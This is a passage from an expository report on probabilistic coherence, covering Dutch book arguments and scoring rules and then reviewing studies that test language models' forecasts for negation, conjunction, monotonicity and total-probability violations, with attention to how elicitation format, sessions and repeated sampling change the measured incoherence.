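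In response, the paper argues that its main conclusion would still hold, because it depends on whether some finite number can rescale the credences to a total of 1, not on how far from 1 their total was. Neither version of the argument affects the dominance theorem, which compares two sets of credences about a fixed list of propositions before anyone learns more.

### Accuracy and good decisions together

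Konek measures practical value by the average shortfall in payoff over two-option choices. This measure is a strictly proper scoring rule, so the theorem also applies to it.

Konek proves that a single change to an agent's credences in a claim and its negation can guarantee gains in both accuracy and practical value. This holds if the scoring rules used for accuracy and practical value are similar enough in how they weight errors at different credences. The Brier score is similar enough to both the log score and the spherical score, but the log and spherical scores are too different from each other. The spherical score is 1 − p/√(x² + (1 − x)²), where x is the credence and p is the probability given to the actual truth value.

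Konek's example is an agent with credence 0.9 in a claim and 0.2 in its negation. To move towards coherence, the agent lowers both credences slightly. The slopes of the penalties determine how much to take from the claim for each 0.01 taken from the negation:

| Scoring rule | Reductions in the claim that guarantee a gain |
|---|---|
| Log | between 0.0050 and 0.0113 |
| Brier | between 0.0089 and 0.0200 |
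| Spherical | between 0.0118 and 0.0265 |

The log and spherical ranges don't overlap, so no small reduction in both credences guarantees a gain under both rules. The full Brier correction, to 0.85 and 0.15, also doesn't guarantee a gain under the spherical score, because the spherical penalty rises from 1.647 to 1.652 if the claim is false.

Konek doesn't fully defend the similarity condition. Using it in place of De Bona and Staffel's convexity requirement allows rules such as the spherical score, which is not convex. But it also makes the argument depend on how a person's standards for accuracy relate to their standards for decisions.

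### A guaranteed gain is not always the best gain

The Brier penalties in Konek's example of Joshua, who gives 0.2 to both heads and tails but knows that the chance of heads is 0.2, show why the dominating credences need not be the best ones to adopt:

| Credences in heads and tails | Brier penalty if heads | Brier penalty if tails | Average at the true chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
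| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 1.28 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

Moving to 0.5 and 0.5 guarantees an improvement, while moving to 0.2 and 0.8 brings a much higher penalty if the coin lands heads. But Joshua knows the chances, and the second move is better on average. Projection is a sensible default only for someone who has no evidence about which credence is wrong.

### Corrected human forecasts

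The benefit can be limited in practice. In 2006, Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues corrected MBA students' stock forecasts to make them coherent. Even after the exact correction, the forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.272, which is less accurate than the 0.25 a person would have scored by giving 0.5 to everything.

For unconditional forecasts, the theorem implies that exact Euclidean projection lowers the total Brier penalty on the forecasts it corrects. Any study that applies this correction will therefore find a lower score. The informative results are the size of the reduction and how projection compares with other methods, such as simple averaging.

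Pooling a panel's answers before the projection can improve the panel's score even when no member is incoherent. Suppose one forecaster gives rain 0.2 and another gives it 0.6. Projection changes both to 0.4, and their combined Brier penalty for this question falls by 0.08 whether or not it rains. Neither forecaster was incoherent, so the whole gain comes from averaging. Not every forecaster benefits, because if it rains, the second would have scored better with the original 0.6. To measure how much incoherence worsens a panel's score, a researcher has to correct each member separately and record the gain before combining the answers.

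### How small the gain can be

If the credences in a claim and its negation sum to 1 + e, the Brier correction subtracts e/2 from each and reduces the total penalty by exactly e²/2, whether the claim is true or false. Credences of 0.5 and 0.6 become 0.45 and 0.55, which reduces the penalty by 0.005. If the sum is 1.02, the reduction is only 0.0002. Because the reduction is proportional to e², halving e leaves only a quarter of the original reduction still to be made.

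Errors about the world can add far more to the penalty than incoherence does. Suppose someone gives 0.98 to a false claim and 0.04 to its negation. Correcting these to 0.97 and 0.03 reduces the total penalty from 1.8820 to 1.8818. Someone who gives the false claim 1 and its negation 0 has a penalty of 2, the highest possible for two coherent credences, but projection would leave those credences unchanged because they are already coherent.

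## Testing a language model for negation, conjunction and monotonicity failures

The simplest tests of a language model's coherence use two or three linked questions. For example, a tester can ask for the probabilities of a claim and its negation and check whether they sum to 1. The tester doesn't need to know whether the claim is true, so the test works even on forecasts about events years away.

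### From linked questions to a guaranteed loss

Each test has four steps:

1. Write questions about propositions with a known logical relation.
2. Ask each question in a separate session, so that the model cannot fit one answer to another, and record the probabilities.
3. Compute the gap, which is the amount by which the answers break the rule.
4. Divide the gap by the number of credences that enter the violated rule. This gives the guaranteed loss per dollar of total stake.

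The table applies these steps to invented answers about a weather station. Every question begins "What is the probability that on 1 June the station will ...".

| Test | Questions | Answers | Gap | Loss per $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | record rain; not record rain | 0.40, 0.70 | 0.40 + 0.70 − 1 = 0.10 | 0.10/2 = 0.05 |
| Monotonicity | record at least 5 mm of rain; record rain | 0.46, 0.40 | 0.46 − 0.40 = 0.06 | 0.06/2 = 0.03 |
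| Conjunction, upper limit | record rain; record a high above 20 °C; record both | 0.40, 0.80, 0.50 | 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10 | 0.10/2 = 0.05 |
| Conjunction, lower limit | record a high above 20 °C; record sunshine; record both | 0.80, 0.70, 0.35 | 0.80 + 0.70 − 1 − 0.35 = 0.15 | 0.15/3 = 0.05 |

The upper limit on a conjunction's probability is a case of monotonicity, so the rule uses only the probabilities of the conjunction and its less probable part. Monotonicity also applies to disjunctions, because each part entails "A or B".

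The lower limit depends on all three credences. In the last row, the opponent sells the model $1 tickets on the high temperature and on sunshine for $1.50 in total, and buys a $1 ticket on the conjunction from it for $0.35, so the model has paid a net $1.15. It gets back $1 if both claims are true ($2 collected minus $1 owed), $1 if only one is true, and nothing if neither is. It therefore loses at least $0.15 on stakes of $3.

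These rates use the neutral/sum measure, which puts different tests on one scale. A gap of 0.10 for negation and a gap of 0.15 for the lower limit are equal on this scale, because in both cases changing each answer by 0.05 could make the answers coherent.

### The first consistency checks

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes logical tests for models whose answers people cannot easily verify, and applies them to chess positions, legal judgments and forecasts. For example, GPT-4 forecast that some sports records would get worse over time, although a record can only improve.

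Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) automated the idea with ten checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They took questions from forecasting websites and news articles and had a language model write negations, conjunctions and other related questions. Another model call rejected sets of questions that lacked the intended logical relation. The forecaster then answered each question separately.

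To score the answers, they treat the probabilities as the opening prices of an automated market maker. A trader who moves the price of a claim from q to p earns ln(p/q) if the claim is true and ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) if it is false. The arbitrage metric is the largest profit that a trader can guarantee by choosing new prices. For credences x in a claim and y in its negation, it is

−2 ln(√(x(1 − y)) + √((1 − x)y))

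The trader earns this profit by moving the claim's price to p, where the profit is the same whether the claim is true or false, and the negation's price to 1 − p. Since the trader's profit is the reduction in the log score's penalty, the arbitrage metric equals the binary KL distance with the coherent value as the first argument.

Credences of 0.5 and 0.6 in a statement and its negation score about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for failure. Credences of 0.89 and 0.01 have a sum equally far from 1 and the same loss of 0.05 per dollar staked, but they score 0.057 because the metric gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1. Credences of 0.98 and 0.06 also fail, although their sum is off by only 0.04.

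Paleka and colleagues also compared the metric with the forecasters' Brier scores. A positive correlation in this table means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate:

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Monotonicity | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
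| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check, which compares P(A) × P(B given A) with P(A and B), was the best guide to accuracy, while the negation check was an unreliable one. Part of the correlation between consistency and accuracy arises because stronger models are better at both. The forecasters' error rates on a general-knowledge exam correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the correlations for all ten checks together.

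The models in this study are now outdated. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the negation check on 58% of the question sets from forecasting sites, the monotonicity check on 27% and the conjunction check on 24%. Almost any error breaks the negation rule, while the other two rules allow a range of answers, so these rates don't mean that o1-mini handled conjunctions better than negations. The model also failed on 56% of pairs of questions that differed only in wording, so sensitivity to wording may explain much of its failure on negation.

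### Later tests of negation, conjunction and monotonicity

In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) wrote 517 uncertain claims with the help of GPT-4o, each with a negation, a more specific version and a more general version. They checked all of them by hand. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and several small open models from 2023 and 2024, and averaged five answers to each question.

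With a plain prompt, the sum of the probabilities for a claim and its negation differed from 1 by more than 0.10 in 72% of pairs on average, and in 59% for GPT-4o. A gap that large means a loss of more than $0.05 per dollar staked. The models ranked the original claim above the more specific one in only 58% of pairs, and below the more general one in 72%. These pass rates are slightly too low because Freedman and Toni counted ties as failures, arguing that the two claims in each pair always differ in probability. Equal credences are still coherent, and a small difference can disappear when a model rounds its answers.

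OpenAI's GPT-5 did much better on negation. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, gave it a task about political events that had already been given to a large group of people, and matched its prompts to the participants' profiles. GPT-5's probabilities for complementary events summed to almost exactly 1, whereas people's sometimes didn't sum to 1 even when the relevant judgments were side by side.

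GPT-5 still made some errors on conjunctions and disjunctions, but only single fallacies. In a single conjunction fallacy, the conjunction gets a higher probability than one of its parts. In a double fallacy, which some of the human participants committed, it gets a higher probability than both. In a disjunction fallacy, "A or B" gets a lower probability than one or both of its parts.

A double fallacy can lose less money than a single one, although psychologists regard it as the stronger form of incoherence. If the parts have credences of 0.40 and 0.45 and the conjunction has 0.50, the fallacy is double and the loss is $0.05 per dollar staked. If the parts instead have credences of 0.10 and 0.60, the fallacy is single but the loss rises to $0.20 per dollar staked.

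Imannezhad and colleagues note that GPT-5's pattern fits early quantum models of judgment, in which a person assesses the likelier event first and this changes how they assess the other. Those models rule out double fallacies, but averaging the probabilities of the two parts is much simpler and also rules them out. The pattern is therefore weak evidence for any particular mechanism.

Newer models often pass the conjunction test. On the English questions in *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never rated a conjunction above its part. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 5% of the time and Mistral Large 10%. Haiku's rate reached 15% in Chinese, while Sonnet violated the rule only in Japanese, at a rate of 5%. The test checks only the upper limit on a conjunction's probability, so a model that rates conjunctions far too low would also pass.

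Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested several coherence rules on the same 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applies. For example, one sentence may entail another, contradict it or do neither. For each label, they asked two models whether it applies, whether it does not apply, and whether one of the other two does. One was Jev, a commercial system that returns probabilities instead of text. The other was Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, for which they used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as its first word.

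| Rule | Jev: mean gap | Jev: loss per $1 | Qwen: mean gap | Qwen: loss per $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A label and its negation sum to 1 | 0.064 | 0.032 | 0.293 | 0.147 |
| A label is no more probable than what it entails | 0.013 | 0.007 | 0.033 | 0.017 |
| The three labels sum to 1 | 0.141 | at least 0.047 | 0.319 | at least 0.106 |

In 196 of 480 negation pairs, Qwen gave both the statement and its negation a probability below 0.5. A program that accepts only statements with a probability above 0.5 would reject both. When Qwen stated its probabilities in writing, the mean negation gap fell to 0.122, so these figures depend partly on how the model is questioned.

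### Confidence in easier questions

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) tested monotonicity with questions that take two steps to answer. For example, a question might ask where the director of a certain film was born, and the easier version would name the director, leaving only the second step. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each version and measured the model's confidence as the share of answers that matched the most common one.

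A Qwen model with 30 billion parameters was less confident on the easier question 31% of the time. For five other models, the rate ranged from 14% to 40%, but the published standard errors imply that each of these rates comes from about 40 questions or fewer. When the Qwen model rated its own answers instead, the rate was 4.9%, but nearly all of those ratings were close to 1, which left little room for a violation.

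The 31% probably overstates the incoherence, because naming the director can lower a coherent agent's confidence. Suppose an agent thinks D and E are equally likely to have directed the film, and gives credence 0.5 to D having been born in Paris and 0.9 to E having been born there. Its credence that the director was born in Paris is 0.7, which should drop to 0.5 when it learns that D directed the film. Matta and colleagues assume that a correct answer to the full question entails a correct answer to the easier question that names the director, but an agent can name the right city while being wrong about the director.

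Chance may also produce some of the violations. If a model's true probability of giving its most common answer were 0.9 on both versions of a question, random variation in 16 samples of each would give the easier version a lower share about 38% of the time. This matters if the 31% includes violations of every size.

Matta and colleagues also asked whether better calibration brings better coherence. A model is calibrated if about 70% of the claims to which it gives a probability of 0.7 are true, and likewise for every other probability. A model that always gives its overall accuracy as its confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet it assigns the same probability to mutually exclusive answers.

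The paper's summary says that common ways of improving calibration leave violations of the probability rules unchanged. Its detailed results are more mixed:

- Telling a small Llama model to think step by step cut its calibration error by 22%. It also cut the average gap between its confidence in a two-step question and the product of its confidences in the steps by 41%.
- A larger Llama model with extra training on human preferences had a lower calibration error than the original, 0.325 instead of 0.365, but the gap on two-step questions was 15% larger.

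Calibration and coherence can therefore improve together or move apart, and a tester has to measure both.

### Total probability

The law of total probability links more answers at once. For any claims X and Z,

P(X) = P(Z) × P(X given Z) + P(not Z) × P(X given not Z)

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested coherence on facts that a model has to infer. In one item, several news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and each source is either careful or careless. The correct probability that a certain newspaper is careful is 0.258. The correct probability that the plant will close is 0.114 if that newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall probability of closure is therefore 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked the model for each probability separately and compared its direct answer for closure with the value calculated from its other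 three answers.

A gap here also lets an opponent guarantee that the model loses money. Suppose a model gives all the parts correctly but answers 0.36 when asked directly, a gap of 0.053. The opponent makes a $1 bet on closure and two more $1 bets on closure, one called off if the newspaper turns out to be careless and the other if it turns out to be careful. The opponent also bets $0.26, the difference between the two conditional probabilities, on the newspaper's type. The model loses $0.053 in every case, or about $0.016 per dollar staked.

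GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent of the seven models that Potash tested. Their direct answers differed from the rebuilt ones by 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5 was the least coherent, with an average gap of 0.37 in log odds, which is about 9 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. All seven models did well on simple calculations when given every number, but the gaps grew when the evidence was verbal and the claim combined several parts. Every model's probabilities for the possible states of the hidden fact summed almost exactly to 1, so checking only the sums would not have revealed this incoherence.

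Within each model, items with larger gaps tended to have larger errors (rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62). This adds to the earlier comparison between forecasters by indicating which of a single model's answers to distrust. Part of the correlation is automatic, because two answers that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth.

*Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, a paper from July 2026, applies the same law to populations. The researchers split a population repeatedly into smaller groups, asked leading models for an estimate about each group, and combined the estimates in proportion to group size. The combined estimates often disagreed with the models' direct estimates for the whole population. When the models answered as members of the groups, the combined estimates were often closer to real human data than the direct ones, a pattern the paper calls the macro fallacy. In Potash's tests,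 by contrast, the rebuilt answer was closer to the truth on only 39% to 49% of items, depending on the model. A disagreement between the direct and rebuilt answers therefore doesn't establish which is more accurate.

### False alarms

A test can also report incoherence where there is none, usually because the questions lack the logical relation that the tester intended.

A question meant as the negation of another may not be its exact complement. "Will the Democrats win?" and "Will the Republicans win?" exclude each other, so their probabilities cannot coherently sum to more than 1, but they can sum to 0.97 because a third candidate might win. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by stating in every question that exactly one of the three labels applies. They also tested whether double negatives, such as "not contradiction", caused the failures. Excluding double negatives reduced Jev's negation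 gap only from 0.064 to 0.057 and increased Qwen's from 0.293 to 0.385, so they don't explain the failures.

When asked to rate a conjunction, a reader may answer a different question from the one intended. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1983 experiment, people read a description of Linda that suggested she was a feminist, and rated "feminist and bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller". Someone who sees both statements may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is *not* a feminist, in which case the ratings can be coherent. Others may judge how well the conjunction fits the description, or how likely Linda is to be a feminist if she is a bank teller. According to Imannezhad and colleagues, the fallacy persists in people even when researchers reword the task to prevent such readings. When testing a model, presenting each statement in a separate session removes the contrast between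 them, and a phrase such as "whether or not she is a feminist" makes the intended meaning explicit. New examples are also better than the Linda story, which a model has probably seen in training.

A conjunction may not entail one of its parts when their deadlines differ. A treaty that is signed and ratified must have been signed, but a model can coherently give 0.3 to "signed and ratified by December" and 0.2 to "signed by June", because the treaty could be signed between those dates. Paleka and colleagues gave each combined question the latest date of its parts. The wording must then keep the earlier deadline for the part that had it, or the conjunction no longer entails that part.

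Rounding creates gaps even when every question is sound. It can account for a loss of up to $0.005 per dollar staked when a model answers to two decimals, and up to $0.025 when it answers in steps of 0.05. Language models' answers can be even coarser. In Li and colleagues' study, Qwen's 960 written answers took only eight different values, and 70% of them were 0.05 or 0.95.

Answers may also vary when the same question is repeated, so Li and colleagues asked Jev each question twice. They calculated that a coherent system with the same variation would show an average negation gap of 0.013. Jev's average gap was about five times as large.

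### Why passing every pairwise test is not enough

Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win an election, and a model gives 0.5 to each candidate's winning and 0.5 to each one's losing. It passes every test on two of these six propositions:

- A candidate's winning and losing sum to 1.
- One candidate's winning entails another's losing, and the two have equal credences.
- Two candidates cannot both win, and their chances of winning sum to no more than 1.
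- At least one of any two candidates must lose, and their chances of losing sum to no less than 1.

Every pair of the model's credences is coherent, but the three chances of winning sum to 1.5, so a Dutch book can guarantee the model a loss of one sixth of the total stake.

Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 0.5 to everything passes several of their checks. That forecaster also passes all four basic tests in the weather table, since a conjunction can be as probable as each of its parts.

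Jev comes close to this pattern in practice. The sum of its probabilities for a label and its negation differs from 1 by only 0.064 on average, but its probabilities for the three labels sum to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items. Li and colleagues traced both errors to Jev giving each single label a probability about 0.047 too high. This excess is counted once in a negation pair and three times in the three-label sum. Adding the three-label sum to the tests would catch this case, but a longer list of questions has many more such combinations, and only a linear programme over all its worlds covers them all.

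## Measuring a model's whole set of answers, and how the question format changes the result

In September 2026, Andrews and Sarkar used a linear programme to score 15 language models on whole sets of forecasts about stock returns. Their study and two others show how much the score depends on elicitation, the procedure for obtaining probabilities from a model. Elicitation includes the wording of the questions, the answer format, and whether the questions are asked in the same session.

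### Fourteen questions about one day's return

Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 trading dates from August to December 2025 and two stocks for each date, for a total of 100 stock-days. They gave the model each stock's previous 60 daily returns, measured in standard deviations, without the company's name, and asked it to forecast the next day's return.

The return falls into one of four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, or at least 1. These ranges can be combined in 16 ways, which leaves 14 events after excluding the empty combination and the one that covers every return. Each question went to a separate session, as if from a different user. The score is the neutral/sum measure, the guaranteed loss per dollar of total stake.

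The earlier example comes from one unusually incoherent set of answers. It has probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 for two narrow ranges and 0.8167 for the wide range they combine to form. Any two of these numbers are coherent together, so the conflict appears only when we compare all three.

The opponent exploits this by buying a third of a $1 ticket on each narrow range, for $0.2611 in total, and selling a third of a $1 ticket on the wide range for $0.2722. If the return lands between −1 and 1, the opponent collects a third of a dollar and owes the same amount. Otherwise no ticket pays. The opponent keeps $0.0111 either way, and no other combination of bets on the 14 answers guarantees more.

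### Results for fifteen models

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had the lowest average loss, at $0.002 per dollar staked. It lost at least $0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least $0.01 on six. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest average, $0.199, which is what an opponent could take from a model whose probabilities for a claim and its negation summed to 1.4. The other 13 models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, fell in between. Andrews and Sarkar used each provider's default reasoning settings and did not test whether a different prompt would change the ranking.

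The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between average loss and Brier score. But the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, while the losses varied by a factor of about 100. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in loss and only 32 differed clearly in Brier score.

Accuracy varies so little partly because daily returns are hard to predict. If returns followed a normal curve, a forecaster who knew only this would expect a Brier score of about 0.205 on the 14 events. Incoherence also adds little to the Brier score. If the credences in a claim and its negation sum to 1.4, correcting them lowers the total penalty by 0.08, or less than 0.006 per event averaged over 14 events.

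Memorization may explain the correlation in some cases. Several models were trained on data from after the forecast dates, and a model that had memorized the actual returns would be both accurate and coherent.

In the total-probability test by Potash, the newer models GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had median gaps of 0.3 and 0.5 percentage points, well below their averages of 1.5 and 1.9, so a minority of items produced most of the incoherence. Each gap comes from four linked answers, so these figures are not comparable with a loss over 14 answers.

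### More links between events

Andrews and Sarkar also asked GPT-OSS-120B about two stocks at once. They scored the 14 events for each stock, then added the 16 joint events, such as "stock A falls below −1 and stock B rises above 1". The joint events raised the average loss by 0.0024, which is more than the entire loss in the basic test.

Adding events can never lower this measure, so some rise was to be expected. To separate the effect of the number of questions from the effect of the links between them, Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of eight events. Each set contained the four ranges for stock A and four joint events. In the linked sets, the joint events split one of stock A's ranges into all its cases, so their probabilities should add up to the probability of that range. In the dispersed sets, each joint event belongs to a different range, so their probabilities don't have to add up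 to the probability of any one range. The average loss was 0.001 higher for the linked sets. A similar comparison for one stock on two days gave a difference of 0.002.

The model was also less coherent about the distant future. For returns two, five and ten years ahead, the average losses were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, each more than three times the average loss for next-day returns.

### What changes in the prompt do

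The next table gives the effects of changing the prompt while keeping the same 14 events. All the results are for GPT-OSS-120B.

| Change | Effect on the guaranteed loss |
|---|---|
| Give the number of past returns in each range | lower |
| Tell the model to count them itself, then adjust by judgment | much higher |
| Name the company | slightly higher |
| Name the company and add a news headline | much higher |
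| Ask about an event and its complement together | lower |
| Ask about two events together, neither of which contains the other | higher |
| Ask about all 14 events together | almost zero |
| Add an irrelevant remark | usually higher, by up to about ten times |

The first two rows differ markedly, even though both direct the model to the same counts. Perhaps the model miscounts differently in different sessions when it has to do the counting.

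The irrelevant remarks included "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and a note that the user's phone battery was at 70%. A small shift towards an irrelevant number can greatly increase the guaranteed loss. Suppose a model would give an event and its complement 0.3 and 0.7, but the mention of 70% moves every answer a tenth of the way towards 0.7. The answers become 0.34 and 0.70, which sum to 1.04. The guaranteed loss is 0.02, about ten times the loss without any remark.

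However, one of the remarks that raised the loss most is a poor test of coherence. In it, the user says their gut puts "the probability" at around 70%, which is weak evidence for whichever outcome the question asks about. A coherent agent that gave the user's opinion some weight would therefore have different evidence when asked about an event than when asked about its complement, so its two answers need not sum to 1. The remark about the phone battery isn't evidence about either outcome, so it can't justify such a difference.

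### Separate conversations and shared ones

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, compared separate and shared conversations for three models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B. They built 30 scenarios from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events. Ten scenarios paired a claim with its negation, ten used a series of six thresholds, and ten paired two wordings of the same claim.

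Across separate conversations, the models broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Gemini gave these answers:

| Questions | Answers | Loss per $1 |
|---|---|---|
| A Democrat wins the 2028 US presidential election; someone who is not a Democrat wins | 0.50, 0.55 | 0.025 |
| Russia controls at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026; at least 75% | 0.60, 0.80 | 0.10 |
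| Conflict between India and Pakistan causes at least 1,000 deaths before 2027; the death toll reaches four figures | 0.03, 0.10 | 0.035 |

When the models answered the questions in a single conversation, where they could see their earlier answers, the violation rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma.

The high rate across conversations is a poor measure of how severe the incoherence was, because Filbry and colleagues counted any deviation as a violation. Suppose a model's answers are coherent on average, but each is equally likely to be 0.05 too low, exactly right or 0.05 too high. A claim and its negation would then fail the test two thirds of the time, although the loss could never exceed $0.05 per dollar staked.

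Some of the pairs are also faulty. In one, the questions are whether Elon Musk will "be removed" as Tesla's chief executive and whether he will "still be" chief executive, but the answer to both could be no if he resigned. In another, blocking a rule and striking it down count as equivalent, although a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. These faults may inflate the rates, but they don't explain the fall, because the same pairs appeared in both settings.

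Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the elementary rules of probability but don't keep the same representation of the events from one conversation to the next. On a less generous reading, asking the questions in one conversation turns the later ones into arithmetic. Once Gemini has written 0.50 for a Democratic win, it can answer the question about the negation by subtracting from 1, without considering the election again.

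The results for GPT-OSS-120B give some support to the arithmetic reading. A shared session lowered the loss for complements but raised it for pairs of events with weaker logical relations. If the session helped by making the model settle on one view of the stock, we would expect it to help with any two events. Asking about all 14 events at once also makes the arithmetic easy, because a model that chooses probabilities for the four ranges can get the rest by addition.

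Reversing the order of the questions would help decide between the readings. If Gemini only subtracts its first answer from 1, starting with the Democratic win should give 0.50 and 0.50, while starting with the negation should give 0.55 for the negation and 0.45 for the Democratic win. Each conversation would be coherent, but the probability of a Democratic win would depend on which question came first. If the shared context leads Gemini to a stable estimate, the order should make little difference.

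Putting questions in the same request doesn't make every system's answers more coherent. When Li and colleagues sent Jev all ten of their questions about an item in a single request, its average negation gap was the same as when they sent the questions separately.

### Coherent within a format, incoherent across formats

Dragonevskiy tested four small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 600 sets of related propositions before trying to remove their incoherence by training. Some propositions were about real facts, such as capitals and the heights of mountains, and others were about invented things. The questions came in three formats: yes or no in Russian, true or false in English, and a numbered choice in Russian. Dragonevskiy took the models' credences from the probabilities of the possible first tokens (words or pieces of words) of the answer.

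The plan, fixed in advance, was to end the project if the median loss within a format was below 0.05 for every model. It was, as the second column shows. Dragonevskiy then examined the negation pairs separately and compared the answers to the same question in the Russian yes/no and English true/false formats:

| Model | Median loss within a format | Negation, Russian (median) | Negation, English (median) | Loss across formats (mean) |
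|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.024 | 0.472 | 0.165 | 0.151 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.000 | 0.177 | 0.001 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0001 | 0.038 | 0.105 | 0.064 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.019 | 0.052 | 0.117 | 0.070 |

The smallest model's loss on negation pairs in Russian was close to the maximum possible, 0.5. The overall median didn't show this because it also covered paraphrases, conjunctions and chains of comparisons, which a model can pass with answers that don't depend on the content. A model that gave "yes" a probability of 0.99 on every question would pass all of these but have a loss of 0.49 on every negation pair.

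In the last column, the opponent buys a ticket at the price from one format and sells the same ticket at the price from the other. A loss of 0.151 per dollar staked means the two probabilities differ by about 0.30 on average. The smallest model's two answers differed by more than 0.5 for a quarter of the propositions. The formats differ in both language and answer words, so the comparison doesn't show which caused the disagreement.

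Dragonevskiy made these comparisons after seeing the main result, so they need confirmation from a new experiment. They do show that a score from a single format can miss most of a model's incoherence.

### Errors in reading the probabilities

Three technical errors in the same study produced wrong probabilities without any warning:

- One answer option was a Cyrillic letter that was also the first token of the Russian word for "true". This inverted the answers, and Dragonevskiy had to discard the first run.
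- A template for the model's reasoning mode used up the first token of the answer, so the program read its probabilities from the wrong place.
- In the numbered-choice format, the answers had almost no correlation with those in the other formats, and an irrelevant opening remark could flip them. Dragonevskiy left this format out of the comparison across formats.

A common safeguard is to check that the expected answer words receive most of the probability. Dragonevskiy excluded cases where they received less than half, but this filter missed all three of the errors that comparing the formats revealed.

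A large disagreement between formats can therefore come from the model or from the program that reads its answers. To tell which, the tester can include obviously true statements, such as "Paris is the capital of France", and their negations. If the program reports a probability near 0 for a true statement, the tester should suspect the program first.

### Low incoherence from extreme confidence

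A near-zero loss can also occur when almost all answers are close to 0 or 1. Dragonevskiy measured how close each answer was to certainty with 1 − H(p)/H(0.5), where H(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no question with probability p. The value is 0 at a credence of 0.5 and 1 at complete certainty. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was close to 1 on almost every type of question. The 10th percentile was between 0.70 and 0.94, depending on the type, and a value of 0.70 corresponds to a credence of about 0.95 or 0.05.

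This confidence did not reflect knowledge. The 7B model's median loss on negations and paraphrases was zero for capitals and people's ages, but 0.43 for the heights of mountains and 0.48 for the lengths of rivers, where it contradicted itself with near certainty. SmolLM3-3B, by contrast, was much more confident about real things than about invented ones.

Comparing models at similar levels of confidence reduces the problem. Li and colleagues repeated their comparison of Jev and Qwen3.8-27B on the 253 negation pairs where both gave similar probabilities to the original statement. On these pairs, Jev's average gap was 0.028 and Qwen's was 0.257, so Jev's advantage did not come from greater confidence.

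### Choosing an elicitation procedure

A tester can take a model's probability for a statement from the number it writes or from its token probabilities. The tester should use the kind that the application will use, or both to describe the model more generally. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should sum to 1. Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities summed to 0.74 on average, while its written probabilities summed to 1.05, so the choice changed even the direction of the error.

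Jev's probability for a label also differed by 0.09 on average between yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, and Qwen's token probability differed by 0.13. Jev's multiple-choice probabilities always sum to 1, so checking only those sums would never reveal a violation.

The prompt's wording should tie the number to the exact statement, because a model may otherwise report how strong the evidence is or how likely some other conclusion is. *BeliefScope* (2026) instructs the model that 100 means accepting the statement as written, 0 means accepting its logical complement, and the number does not rate how relevant or persuasive the evidence is.

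*Separate or shared sessions.* Separate sessions are right for testing a public chatbot, where different users ask related questions and may compare or combine the answers. If one program collects all the probabilities in a single conversation and acts on them there, the tester should use a shared session and vary the order of the questions.

The measured incoherence depends on how many times each question is asked. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (Imel and Qi, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers 0.2 or 0.8 at random, both to a claim and to its complement. The average answers are 0.5 and 0.5, which are coherent, but the sum of one answer to each question differs from 1 by 0.3 on average. Averaging repeated answers before scoring reduces this gap only gradually. With five answers to each question, the expected gap is still about 0.15, and with 100 it is about 0.03.

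The number of repeats worth running depends on the model. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times to 95% of Andrews and Sarkar's questions, so averaging hardly helped. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested a forecaster that combined GPT-5.1 with web search. Averaging ten runs cut its violations of the sum-to-1 rules by 42% and its monotonicity violations by 53%. A small pilot with repeated questions will show whether averaging helps a given model.

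The tester also has to decide whether to average the answers across runs and score the result, or score each run and average the scores. The first method measures the coherence of the model's typical answers, while the second measures the coherence a user will encounter when asking each question once. If the score is the guaranteed loss, the second method never gives a lower result than the first.

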